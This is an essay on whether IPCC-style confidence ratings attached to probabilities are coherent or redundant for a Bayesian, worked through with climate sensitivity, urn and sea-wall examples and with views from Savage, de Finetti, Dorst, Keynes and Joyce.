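# Whether confidence ratings reported alongside probabilities are coherent for a Bayesian

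## Likelihood and confidence in IPCC reports, and what a Bayesian credence is

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, often gives two ratings for a single finding. One is a *likelihood*, a term such as "likely" that stands for a range of probabilities, and the other is a level of *confidence*, from very low to very high. Intelligence agencies also pair probabilities with confidence levels, as does someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent but says they have low confidence in that figure. According to Bayesianism, the standard theory of rational belief and decision, a person's probability for a claim should already reflect all their evidence, so there seems to be nothing left for a second rating to measure.

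The usual example in this debate is equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The *Summary for Policymakers* of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021) gives a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C, with high confidence. It also gives a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end but only medium confidence in the upper end. In his lecture slides *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (2025), the decision theorist Brian Hill restates the upper end as "very likely below 5°C (medium confidence)". This is slightly weaker than the original, because a very likely range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which makes the probability that ECS lies below 5°C about 95 per cent.

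Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, who wrote the IPCC chapter behind the summary, kept 5°C as the upper bound for ECS but lowered their confidence in it to medium because they could not rule out higher values. They had four lines of evidence: the physics of climate feedbacks, the instrumental record of warming, ancient climates, and "emergent constraints", which are relations across climate models between ECS and something scientists can observe. All four help to exclude values below 1.5°C, but they constrain the upper end less well. Emergent constraints gave an upper bound of 5°C, while feedback physics alone gave a very likely range reaching 7.7°C, and the warming record does not constrain the upper end by itself. A statistical combination that left out the emergent constraints also put the 95th percentile close to 5°C.

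That reason is odd if taken literally, because a range that stops at the 95th percentile already leaves a probability of about 5 per cent for higher values, just as it does for values below 2°C, where confidence is high. If "cannot rule out" meant only "has a probability above zero", the medium rating would repeat what the likelihood had already conveyed. The rating presumably concerns how good the evidence is for putting the bound at 5°C and not at 6°C or 7°C. A Bayesian will want to know whether that is a separate thing to report.

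### The two scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the likelihood and confidence scales and the rules for using them. The IPCC kept the same note for the Sixth Assessment Report (O'Reilly, 2022, in *Uncertainty*). The Seventh is now in draft, and expert review of its first volume, on physical science, is scheduled for 10 August to 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026). The rules below are those of the Fifth and Sixth reports, and the Seventh may use different ones.

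The likelihood terms have these meanings:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

*Supplementary terms, which authors may use where they fit.

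The ranges overlap, so anything very likely is also likely, and their boundaries are deliberately fuzzy. The numbers may come from statistics, climate models or expert judgement. Authors who know enough to give a narrower range or a whole probability distribution should do that instead. "Likelihood" here is unrelated to the "likelihood function" in statistics. Mastrandrea and colleagues also say that authors should not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

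To assign confidence, a team of authors first grades the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. These two grades place the finding in a grid of nine cells, where confidence increases towards the corner with robust evidence and high agreement. The team then chooses one of five confidence levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. No formula converts a cell into a level, so two teams could reasonably choose different levels for the same cell. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report only the two grades and assign no confidence level. They should use "low" and "very low" confidence only for matters of major concern, and explain why they are presenting such a finding.

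Mastrandrea and colleagues write that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". The IPCC has not always followed this rule. In *Technical Summary*, another part of the Sixth Assessment Report, Arias, Bellouin and colleagues (2021) define likelihood as "a quantified measure of confidence in a finding". On that definition, likelihood is confidence expressed in numbers, so a finding with both ratings has two measurements of the same thing.

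Most published findings carry either a likelihood or a confidence level, not both. When a finding has a likelihood but no stated confidence level, the guidance is that readers should assume high or very high confidence. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017) point out in *Climate Change Assessments* that every probability in these reports therefore has a confidence level, stated or implied. The upper bound on ECS is unusual only in that its confidence level was below the default and so had to be stated. The bound also fits poorly with another part of the guidance, which expects high or very high confidence wherever a likelihood is assigned to an event.

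### What a Bayesian means by a probability

Hill sums up Bayesianism in three tenets: probabilities represent beliefs, people revise those probabilities by a rule called conditioning, and they choose what maximises expected utility. An *orthodox* Bayesian adds that a rational person has one precise probability for each claim. This probability is called a *credence*, and it expresses the person's degree of belief as a number from 0 to 1.

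Bets are one traditional way to give the number a meaning. If Anna's credence that ECS is below 5°C is 0.95, she regards 95p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if ECS is below 5°C and nothing otherwise, and she will buy or sell at that price. Suppose her credence that ECS is 5°C or more is 0.15, so she will also pay 15p for the opposite ticket. If she buys both, she spends £1.10 and exactly one ticket pays £1, so she loses 10p whatever ECS turns out to be. If her two credences added up to less than 1, someone could guarantee her a loss by buying both tickets from her.

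A set of credences is *coherent* when no combination of bets at the prices it sets guarantees a loss. Credences are coherent if they obey the rules of probability, for instance that the credences in a claim and in its denial sum to 1. Philosophers call this a Dutch book argument. It has force even if nobody actually bets, because Anna's mistake is to value a certain £1 at £1.10 when it comes as two tickets. Hill lists the argument among the standard supports for Bayesianism, along with the "representation theorems", which prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility with some probability function.

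Conditioning governs how credences change. On learning some evidence *E*, a person's new credence in a hypothesis *H* should equal the old credence in *H* given *E*:

P_new(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

Let *H* be the claim that ECS is below 2°C, and suppose Anna starts with a credence of 0.5 in *H* (all the figures here are invented). She learns of a result from ancient climates that was nine times as probable if *H* is false as if *H* is true. Her odds on *H* fall from 1:1 to 1:9, a credence of 0.1. She then learns of an equally strong and independent result from the instrumental record, and her odds fall to 1:81, a credence of about 0.012. The IPCC chapter on ECS uses a qualitative version of this reasoning, in which two independent lines of evidence that each give a low value of ECS a low probability together give it a lower one.

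Both 0.1 and 0.012 come from correct conditioning, but on different bodies of evidence. Under the requirement of *total evidence*, Anna's credence must rest on everything relevant that she knows, so once she has both results it must be 0.012. The Bayesian's complaint about confidence ratings starts from the fact that the amount, quality and agreement of the evidence all affect the credence that conditioning produces, and IPCC authors use these same features to choose a confidence level.

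Credences then feed into choice. The expected utility of an action *f* is the sum, over the possible states of the world *s*, of the probability of each state times the utility of what *f* leads to in that state:

EU(*f*) = Σ p(*s*) × u(*f*(*s*))

Suppose building a sea wall would lower a town's utility by 5 units, and a flood without the wall would lower it by 100. If the probability of a flood is 10 per cent, the expected utility is −10 without the wall and −5 with it, so the town should build. If the probability is 2 per cent, the expected utility without the wall is −2, so the town should not build. The break-even probability is 5 per cent. Now suppose the town has an IPCC-style finding that a flood is "very unlikely", which means a probability of 0 to 10 per cent. The expected utility formula doesn't determine whether to build, because the range includes probabilities on both sides of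 5 per cent. If the finding also comes with "medium confidence", the formula has no term for that rating.

Bradley and colleagues describe the same two mismatches: the probability ranges are too imprecise for the standard model, and the confidence levels have no role in it. An orthodox Bayesian can answer the first by choosing a number within the range. The philosopher John Broome, whom they quote, advises policymakers to stay with expected value theory and "do your best with probabilities and values". Choosing a number still gives the confidence level no role.

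### Two urns

An example shows what a single credence leaves out. Two urns contain black and white balls in unknown proportions. Anna has drawn two balls from the first, putting each back, and one was black. She has made a million draws from the second in the same way, and half were black. For each urn, what should her credence be that the next ball is black?

For both urns the answer is 1/2. If she began by treating every proportion of black balls as equally probable, conditioning on *k* black balls in *n* draws gives a credence of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for the next draw. That is 2/4 for the first urn and 500,001/1,000,002 for the second. But she knows far more about the second urn. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence, as opposed to which way it points, the weight of evidence. Charles Sanders Peirce had already written in 1878, in a passage that Hill quotes,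 that to express a state of belief properly, "not one number but two are requisite", the second depending on the amount of knowledge behind the first.

The IPCC's rules and the orthodox Bayesian's differ on the first urn. With a million draws, an IPCC author could report a probability of 50 per cent and leave the confidence unstated. With only two, the author would be close to the situation covered by the guidance under which authors should not use "about as likely as not" and should describe the evidence instead. The Bayesian reports 1/2 in both cases. Bradley and colleagues use a version of Karl Popper's case, which compares an untested coin with one that has landed heads in about half of 1,000 tosses. They report the critics' view that a precise 1/2 for the untested coin takes "a leap of faith".

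### Three questions in one

The question of whether it is coherent to add a confidence rating to a probability contains up to three separate questions, which can have different answers.

The narrowest question is whether the rating contradicts the probability. It can if the rating is itself a probability for the same claim. Suppose "medium confidence" meant a credence of 0.6 that ECS is below 5°C. An author who also held the 0.95 implied by the likelihood would pay 95p for a ticket worth £1 if the claim is true, sell an identical ticket for 60p, and lose 35p for certain. That is incoherence in the strict Bayesian sense. The formal ban on reading confidence as a probability would exclude this, but the definition in the *Technical Summary* permits that reading. If the likelihood is instead about the climate and the rating is about the state of the evidence, the two cannot conflict in this way,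 just as a probability of 1/2 does not conflict with the fact that it was assigned after two draws.

A confidence rating that contradicts nothing may still add no information. If authors wrote "high confidence" whenever a probability exceeded 90 per cent, readers would learn nothing from the phrase that they couldn't learn from the number. A rating that tracked the number of draws from an urn would add information, because nobody can recover that number from a credence of 1/2. Anna, who made the draws, would learn nothing from her own rating, but it would tell someone who sees only her credence about the evidence behind it.

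Suppose Anna is offered £1 if the next ball is black, and she must choose the urn without seeing any more draws. Her credence is 1/2 for each urn, so the bets have the same expected utility and she should be indifferent. Bradley and colleagues think it natural to prefer betting on the well-tested coin to betting on the unknown one, and point out that a Bayesian cannot have that preference. Hill draws the same contrast with two urns of 100 balls, one with an unknown mixture of red and black and the other with exactly 50 of each. The Bayesian is indifferent between them, while the economist Daniel Ellsberg's well-known answer was to bet on the known urn. An orthodox Bayesian can therefore agree that "after two draws" is consistent with a credence of 1/2, and that it is new information to anyone who did not watch, but still insist that it is no reason to pay more for a bet on the other urn.

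## The argument that one credence already says everything

An orthodox Bayesian can agree that Anna knows far more about the second urn and still deny that she has a second thing to report. The case for the single number has three premises:

1. A person's credence in a claim rests on all their relevant evidence, including whatever they know about the quality of that evidence.
2. If they are unsure what the right probability is, their credence is the average of the candidate figures, each weighted by how probable they think it is.
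3. The expected utility of an option depends on their credences and utilities and on nothing else.

Suppose a scientist discovers that one of the studies behind her estimate of climate sensitivity used a faulty temperature record. She gives the study less weight, which changes her credence. If the discovery leaves her wavering between two figures, she averages them, and the average is all she needs to choose a policy. Her credence then fully reflects the fault, so if she also marked the result "low confidence" and acted more cautiously because of the mark, she would be counting the fault twice.

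The first premise does not require everyone with the same evidence to have the same credence. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the subjective theory of probability, wrote in *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability* (1951) that a probability is somebody's actual belief and not a uniquely "rational" one. On his view, evidence determines a person's credence only in combination with the credences she started with. That is enough for the argument, which concerns what one person has left to say after taking account of everything she knows.

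As for the third premise, one might hope to get confidence into a decision by using it as a set of weights. Let *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ be the candidate probability functions and α₁, …, αₙ a person's confidence in each, scaled to add up to 1. Bradley and colleagues consider valuing an option *f* by its confidence-weighted expected utility:

V(*f*) = Σ αᵢ × EU_*p*ᵢ(*f*)

Expected utility is a weighted sum, and the order of the two sums makes no difference, so V(*f*) equals the expected utility of *f* under the single averaged function Σ αᵢ*p*ᵢ. The person therefore chooses exactly as an orthodox Bayesian with that function would. Bradley and colleagues object that nobody who follows the rule can prefer betting on the well-tested coin, but a defender of the single number would reply that this preference is a mistake.

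Broome similarly advises staying with expected value theory because he considers it very well founded. He warns people who lack firm probabilities not to despair and turn to some other method. But this advice is about how to choose, and a policymaker could follow it exactly and still want to know how rough the probabilities were.

### Savage on probabilities of probabilities

In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), the statistician Leonard Savage understood the wish for a second rating. He observed that people feel "sure" of some probabilities and "unsure" of others, and he complained that neither his theory nor any other device he knew of made the distinction less vague. A second-order probability, meaning a probability for a claim about what some other probability is, seemed like a way to sharpen it, but Savage thought the difficulties were insurmountable.

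Savage credited one of them to the mathematician Max Woodbury. If the probability of an event *B* is uncertain, and second-order probabilities cover its possible values, then *B* also has a single precise "composite" probability, the expected value of the uncertain one. Anyone who introduced the second layer to avoid summing up their opinion of *B* in one precise number still ends up with one, and in Savage's words "nothing would have been accomplished".

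Savage also worried about a regress. Someone who gives equal weight to 0.01 and 0.19 may be unsure that the weights should be equal, then unsure about that, and so on. He found such an endless hierarchy hard to interpret and less realistic than a single layer. Woodbury's objection would still apply, since averaging over all the layers gives one number.

The regress seems the weaker of the two objections. A thermometer's stated margin of error is useful even if nobody states a margin of error for that margin, and a person can likewise stop at two layers. Woodbury's collapse argument is harder to avoid, but it applies only to ratings that are themselves probabilities. Savage mentions in a footnote that one could instead represent an unsure opinion by a set of probability measures. If the members of the set carry no weights, the argument doesn't apply, because it uses those weights to average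 the members into a single probability.

### Two people with the same credence

Take two towns with sea walls of the same new design. Ben is sure that the right probability of such a wall failing this winter is 0.10. Clara thinks the builder's concrete is either sound, in which case the right figure is 0.01, or faulty, in which case it is 0.19, and she gives the two possibilities equal credence. Her credence that the wall in the first town will fail is

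0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.10

which is also Ben's credence. Each of them would pay up to £10 for a ticket worth £100 if that wall fails, and would sell the ticket at the same price. Nobody who offered them bets on one wall could tell them apart.

Larger bets would not reveal anything more, at least on the traditional account of betting. De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, assumed that a person who sets a betting ratio of 0.30 will pay 3 lire for a chance to win 10, and 300 lire for a chance to win 1,000. The redundancy argument depends on this assumption. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, rejects it because he thinks people may reasonably refuse at high stakes the odds they would take at low ones.

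Now consider both walls together, and suppose that, given the right figure, the failure of one wall is independent of the failure of the other. Ben's credence that both will fail is 0.10², or 0.01. Clara has to average the two squares:

0.5 × 0.01² + 0.5 × 0.19² = 0.0181

In general the result is the square of the average plus the variance of the candidate figures, here 0.01 + 0.0081. Their credences in the three possible outcomes are:

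| Outcome | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Both walls fail | 0.0100 | 0.0181 |
| Exactly one fails | 0.1800 | 0.1638 |
| Neither fails | 0.8100 | 0.8181 |

Clara thinks it more likely than Ben does that the walls will either both fail or both hold, because they are made from the same concrete. She would pay £1.81 for a ticket worth £100 if both fail, and Ben would pay £1.

The difference does not always affect what they should do. Both expect 0.2 failures on average, so if an insurer loses 100 units of utility for each failure, both put the expected loss at 20. But if the insurer loses 100 units from one failure and is ruined by two, a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 28 units by Ben's credences and about 34.5 by Clara's. If another company offers to take over the whole risk for 30 units, the insurer should accept if it trusts Clara and refuse if it trusts Ben.

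An orthodox Bayesian has a good reply to this apparent refutation of the argument. Clara's 0.0181 is an ordinary credence that both walls will fail, and it goes into the expected utility formula as any other credence would. Her doubts about the concrete already appear in her credences about combinations of events. Someone who knew all of those credences would not also need a second-order probability, but it would help someone who knew only her credence of 0.10 in a single failure, because Ben shares that credence and has a different credence that both walls will fail. So a confidence rating can be redundant when added to all of a person's credences but still informative when added to just one. Ratings in IPCC findings are added to just one, because each finding gives a probability for a single claim and not its authors' credences in every combination of claims.

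Savage gives the extreme case of a person who is sure that the probability of heads on the first toss of a penny is 1/2 but doesn't think the penny is fair. They are convinced that it either always lands heads or always lands tails, and they think the two equally probable. Their credence in two heads running is therefore 1/2, whereas someone who believed the penny was fair would say 1/4.

### What the inner probability is a probability of

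The phrase "the right figure" has so far gone unexplained. Write *q*(*A*) for the right figure for a claim *A*, whatever that turns out to mean. Averaging is correct only if the person's credence obeys

P(*A* | *q*(*A*) = *x*) = *x*

so that on learning that the right figure is 0.19, and nothing else, they adopt 0.19 themselves. The average then follows from the rules of probability, since P(*A*) is the sum, over the possible values *x*, of P(*q*(*A*) = *x*) × *x*.

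Philosophers call the condition Miller's principle, after David Miller, who argued in *A Paradox of Information* (1966) that it leads to absurdity. With "the right figure for not-*A*" in place of *x*, the principle implies that, given that *A* and not-*A* have the same right figure, the credence in *A* should equal the right figure for not-*A*. But *A* and not-*A* can have the same figure only if it is 1/2, and given a figure of 1/2 the credence in *A* should be 1/2. The right figure for not-*A* is therefore 1/2, whatever claim *A* is. The usual solution is to allow only particular numbers in place of *x*, and not descriptions such as "the right figure for not-*A*", whose value the person may not know.

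With that restriction the principle is consistent. Whether it is true depends on what *q* is.

In the sea wall case, *q* is most naturally read as a physical chance. Faulty concrete gives a wall a real tendency to fail, which engineers could estimate from a few hundred walls. On this reading, Miller's principle is close to David Lewis's Principal Principle and hard to dispute, and Clara's second-order probabilities are just her credences about concrete.

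De Finetti did not believe in physical chances and, according to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, held that no objective interpretation of probability makes sense. He therefore had to explain what statisticians mean by a coin's "unknown probability", and he did so using *exchangeability*. A person's credences about a sequence of tosses are exchangeable if they don't depend on the order of the results, so that heads-heads-tails is as probable as tails-heads-heads. De Finetti proved that anyone whose credences about an endless sequence are exchangeable has the same credences as someone who averages over the possible values of an unknown chance, giving each value a definite weight.

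Savage uses this theorem to translate talk of unknown chances. If a statistician says that a coin's chance of heads is unknown to her but certainly no higher than 1/2, she means that her credences are exchangeable, with all the weight on values up to 1/2, so her credence in *n* heads in a row is at most (1/2)ⁿ. The weights also approximately match her credences about the proportion of heads in a long run of tosses. In these terms, Clara has a credence of 1/2 that about 1 per cent of a long series of such walls would fail, and 1/2 that about 19 per cent would. She can say everything she believes without mentioning an unknown probability, as one would expect if the second layer is redundant.

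Neither version works for a claim whose truth is already settled. Hill's example is the IPCC finding that 1983–2012 was likely the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere. The claim is either true or false, so the probability in it must describe somebody's belief. De Finetti accepted such beliefs, writing in a 1974 preface (quoted in the Bayesian Spectacles blog post *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*) that it makes no difference whether a person is uncertain about the future or about an unnoticed past. But if the claim has a physical chance at all, the chance is now 1 or 0. Anyone with a credence of 0.8 in the claim therefore has a credence of 0.8 that its chance is 1 and 0.2 that its chance is 0, so two people with the same credence could not differ as Ben and Clara do. The same holds for claims about climate sensitivity, if it has one fixed value.

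An event does not have to be repeatable to have a chance. A particular radium atom can decay only once, but it has a definite chance of decaying in the next hour, which physicists know from watching many other radium atoms. Savage's example of a claim to which frequencies don't apply is that France will become a monarchy within the next decade. If the future is open, that may also have a chance strictly between 0 and 1, but there is no series of similar decades from which to estimate it.

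Perhaps, then, the inner probability is the person's own credence. De Finetti ruled this out because he thought one's own belief "cannot be unknown to oneself", and if he was right, the second-order probability of one's actual credence is always 1. Brian Skyrms disagreed in *Higher Order Degrees of Belief* (1980). The strength of a person's belief is a fact about that person, and Skyrms saw no reason why people could not be uncertain of such facts about themselves. Savage's experience supports Skyrms, since Savage admitted that he could only roughly determine his own probability that a Democrat would win the next presidential election.

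This second-order probability makes sense for one-off events, but it cannot be what Clara has. If she were unsure whether her present credence was 0.01 or 0.19 and averaged the two, her credence would be 0.10, a value she was certain it did not have. The example works only if she is wrong about her own credence. A policymaker would have little use for the information anyway, because it concerns how well the authors know their own credences. If *q* is instead the credence Clara will have next year, after engineers have tested more concrete, she can be unsure of it without being wrong about her present credence. A confidence rating might usefully convey the range over which she expects her credence to move.

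The inner probability could also be someone else's. Gaifman's *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (1988) develops a general mathematical theory of such cases, in which *q* can be an expert's opinion. Miller's principle then describes what it is to defer to the expert. This interpretation also makes sense for events that happen only once, because an expert can have a credence of 0.7 about the warmest 30-year period as easily as about a coin.

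Much depends on what the expert knows. An ideal reasoner who knew everything would have a credence of 1 or 0, and the problem with settled claims would return. If the expert had instead seen rather more evidence than Clara, then for all Clara knows the expert could reasonably have a credence of either 0.01 or 0.19, and averaging works for one wall. It does not yet work for two, because even if Clara learned that the expert's credence in each failure was 0.19, the expert might, like Clara, be unsure about the concrete, and so have a credence in both failures well above 0.19². Assuming that the failures are independent given the right figure is natural when the figure is a chance, but it is an extra assumption when the figure is somebody's credence.

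The remaining option is an ideal reasoner who has the same evidence as Clara and whose credence is whatever that evidence supports. This option is closest to what the IPCC asks its authors to grade, and it makes sense for any claim, repeatable or not. It also poses the biggest problem for the second premise.

*Higher-Order Evidence* (Dorst 2020) surveys the debate over whether a rational person can be unsure what their evidence supports. Some philosophers hold that this is impossible. They think that if the evidence supports a credence of 0.6, it also supports certainty that 0.6 is the rational credence. A second-order probability would then add nothing, because its only rational value would be 1. This view is hard to reconcile with ordinary cases. For example, someone who does a long calculation after sleeping badly may be right to wonder whether their confidence in the answer is justified.

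Suppose such doubts can be rational. In one of Dorst's models, a person hears an argument that a universal basic income is affordable. A good argument usually seems good, but so do the bad arguments that people bother to repeat. If the argument is good, the rational credence that it is good is 0.8, and if it is bad, the rational credence that it is good is 0.4. Say that it is in fact good and that Clara responds rationally, with a credence of 0.8. She has a credence of 0.8 that she is in the first case and 0.2 that she is in the second, so the average of the candidate figures is

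0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72

Clara's credence is rational in the model, but it does not match the average. Miller's principle also fails, because if she learned that the rational credence was 0.8, she could infer that the argument was good and should move her credence to 1.

The problem does not depend on the numbers chosen. Dorst reports a general result, originally due to the economist Dov Samet, that if a rational credence always equals the expected value of the rational credence, then rational people are never unsure what the rational credence is. So if the second premise is a claim about what the evidence supports, it is true only when rational people are certain what the rational credence is, leaving no range of values to average.

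The philosopher Adam Elga proposed a repair. When Clara learns what the rational credences are, she should adopt the credences that would be rational *given that information*. In the example these are 1 if the argument is good and 0 if it is bad, and their weighted average is 0.8, as it should be. Her credence is again an average, but not of the 0.8 and 0.4 she was undecided between.

Elga's principle permits strange cases, such as one that Dorst adapts from Timothy Williamson. An unmarked clock has a single hand at one of the twelve hours, and a glance narrows its position only to the true hour and the hour on either side. If the hand is at 2, the rational credence that it is at an odd hour is 2/3, because 1 and 3 are odd. If it is at 1 or 3, the rational credence in "odd" is only 1/3. The evidence therefore always favours the wrong answer, and anyone who learned that it favoured "odd" should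 conclude that the hand was at an even hour. Dorst's own proposal, Trust, rules this out. Under Trust, learning that the evidence supports being confident of a claim should make a person confident of it. Readers of a confidence rating presumably assume something like Trust.

Because averaging fails, the second rating has something to describe, though it still plays no part in decisions. Clara has one credence, 0.8, and an orthodox Bayesian would still tell her to base her bets on it. In Dorst's example of ambiguous evidence, a man takes two tubes of toothpaste and a live jellyfish out of a bag, and an onlooker has to judge how likely the next item is to be toothpaste. Dorst reports that Jennifer Carr argues the evidence may support a precise credence together with uncertainty about what that credence is. An onlooker who said "60 per cent, low confidence" could mean that her credence is 0.6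 and that she doubts whether it is the one her evidence supports. She would not be contradicting herself, and nobody could work out her doubts from the 0.6.

### How far the argument reaches

The redundancy argument works for one person with coherent credences who must take or leave one bet on one claim and will learn nothing before it pays out. A preference for the well-tested coin is not a counterexample, because anyone who defends that preference is rejecting the third premise.

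The single figure may no longer be enough when there is a second bet or a second person. If the first of the two walls fails, Clara's credence that the second will fail rises to 0.181, while Ben's stays at 0.10. An insurer who hears only "10 per cent" from one of them cannot tell whether to pay 30 units to get rid of the risk.

The argument also assumes that the person's credences are already coherent, and Savage knew that real people's are not. He imagines someone who considers all 32 possible results of five coin tosses equally probable, but who also thinks that four or more heads is more probable than heads on the first two tosses. These opinions conflict, because the first implies a probability of 6/32 for four or more heads and 8/32 for heads on the first two. The rules of probability require a change but do not determine which opinion should change. Savage would keep the judgement about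 the 32 results and give up the other, since people resolve such conflicts by keeping the opinions they are sure of and giving up those they are unsure of. A climate scientist whose probability for high climate sensitivity conflicts with her probabilities for the feedbacks that produce it must also choose which to revise, and she cannot do so from the probabilities alone.

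## Confidence as the resilience of a credence

If engineers tested the concrete in Clara's wall, her credence of 0.10 that the wall will fail would move to 0.01 or 0.19, while Ben's would stay at 0.10. An orthodox Bayesian can describe this difference using credences alone, because Clara's present conditional credences already fix how she would respond to each result. A confidence rating could summarize these conditional credences. Higher confidence in "10 per cent" would mean that new evidence is less likely to move the figure far.

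This property is usually called *resilience*. According to *Credal resilience*, a short reference entry on the effective altruism website EA Forum, a credence is more resilient the less one expects new evidence to change it. Unlike a second-order probability about chances, resilience makes sense for settled questions, since new tree-ring data could still change someone's credence about which 30-year period was warmest.

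### Keynes's weight and Popper's penny

Keynes distinguished the weight of an argument from its probability because new evidence can move them in different directions. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, gives the example of a forecast that tomorrow will not be windy. The forecast lowers the probability of wind but increases the weight, since you now have more relevant evidence. Keynes assumed that every piece of relevant evidence adds weight, though he doubted that anyone could measure weight.

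In 1958 the philosopher Karl Popper used the weight of evidence to attack the idea of probability as degree of belief. Stigler (2024), in *Bayesian issues in the 1950s*, reproduces the argument, which Popper called the paradox of ideal evidence. Before anyone has tossed a certain penny, a Bayesian may have a credence of 1/2 that a given toss will land heads. She then reads a report of a million tosses in which the number of heads was within 20 of 500,000, and her credence is still 1/2. On the standard definition, which goes back to Keynes, evidence is relevant to a claim only if it changes the claim's probability. The million tosses are therefore irrelevant to the next one, which Popper found "a little startling".

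Savage wrote to Popper that he saw no paradox. For someone who has read the report, the probability that the next two tosses both land heads is 1/4 (assuming the penny has no tendency to alternate). For someone who knows nothing about the penny, it is higher, and it is 1/3 if she treats every possible bias as equally probable. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey answered by considering how the credence would respond to further evidence. If the untested penny lands heads once, her credence in heads on the following toss rises from 1/2 to 2/3, while the same result hardly changes the credence for the tested penny.

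These are two forms of the same answer. The probability of two heads is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, which is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 for the untested penny and about 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for the tested one. Popper's reply did not address Savage's point, and he reprinted the paradox essentially unchanged in 1959. Stigler thinks Popper mistook the Bayesian's opinion, which was a distribution over the penny's possible biases, for a point on a one-dimensional scale.

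Peden points out that this answer doesn't solve the problem with the definition of relevance, because the million tosses still don't change the probability of heads. Under Keynes's stricter definition, evidence is relevant if something it implies would change the probability. Rudolf Carnap proved that this makes almost any statement relevant to almost any other. For example, "there is a planet beyond Pluto" implies "there is a planet beyond Pluto or dark energy exists", which raises the probability that dark energy exists, so the planet would count as evidence about dark energy. A Bayesian could instead call evidence relevant if it changes either the credence or how the credence would respond to specified further evidence, such as more tosses.

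### Measuring resilience

With the uniform prior from earlier, one more black ball from Anna's first urn raises her credence from 2/4 to 3/5, or from 0.5 to 0.6. One more black ball from the second urn, after a million draws, raises her credence from 0.5 to 500,002/1,000,003, an increase of about 0.0000005.

Skyrms (1977), in *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity*, turned such comparisons into a measure. Choose a set of other claims that the person might learn, leaving out any that would settle *q* itself. If her present credence in *q* is *a*, and P_*j*(*q*) is what it would become after learning the *j*th combination of those claims, then

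resiliency = 1 − max_*j* |*a* − P_*j*(*q*)|

Suppose *q* is "the ball after next is black" and Anna might learn only the colour of the next ball. The resiliency of her credence is then 0.9 for the first urn and 0.9999995 for the second. The formula uses the largest possible change in her credence, so it counts a discovery fully even if she considers it almost impossible. If the set of things she might learn includes the claim that 99 per cent of the balls are black, the resiliency is at most 0.51 for both urns.

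One way round this is to weight each possibility by its probability, as a variance does. Stigler gives the variance of Anna's opinion about the proportion of black balls, after *k* black balls in *n* draws:

(*k* + 1)(*n* − *k* + 1) / [(*n* + 2)²(*n* + 3)]

For the small sample this is 0.05, a standard deviation of about 0.22. For the large sample the standard deviation is 0.0005.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to extend this treatment to claims that don't involve urns. In his *Probability Theory*, A_p stands for the odd proposition that the probability of *A* is *p* regardless of anything else one has been told. A person spreads her credence over the different values of *p*, and her credence in *A* is the mean of that distribution. *The Ap distribution*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, describes this as a way to give a probability about a probability. Jaynes compared a penny he had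 examined with the claim that there was once life on Mars, and gave both a probability of about 1/2. Five tails in a row would not change his mind about the penny, while a single new fact about Mars might change his credence completely. His distribution is therefore narrow for the penny and wide for Mars.

"Regardless of anything else" can't be literally right, because someone who learns that *A* is true must have a credence of 1 in it, whatever *p* was. The definition works if it covers only evidence that bears on *A* through *p*, as earlier tosses bear on the next toss through the penny's bias. But then A_p is an ordinary unknown statistical parameter, and life on Mars has no obvious parameter of that kind.

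James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, separated three properties of evidence in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005). Its *balance* is how far it tells for or against a claim, its *weight* is how much of it there is, and its *specificity* is how well it discriminates between the claim and the alternatives. Balance shows up in the credence itself. Joyce thought that weight shows up in the stability of a person's credences about chances, and measured the weight of *E* for a claim *X* as

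w(*X*, *E*) = Σ_*x* | P(ch(*X*) = *x* | *E*) × (*x* − P(*X* | *E*))² − P(ch(*X*) = *x*) × (*x* − P(*X*))² |

where ch(*X*) is the chance of *X*. For each possible chance, the formula takes its squared distance from the person's credence, weighted by its probability, and compares the result before and after the evidence.

Clara starts with equal credence in chances of 0.01 and 0.19, so each contributes 0.5 × 0.09² = 0.00405. A test that proves the concrete sound reduces both contributions to zero, so its weight is 0.0081. An inconclusive test that leaves her 90 per cent sure the concrete is sound has a weight of about 0.0052. If a second test then contradicts that result and returns her to 50 per cent, its weight is also about 0.0052, because the formula ignores the direction of each change. Yet the second test has made her credence less resilient. Joyce's formula therefore measures how much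 evidence changes the distribution, which is not always how much it increases resilience.

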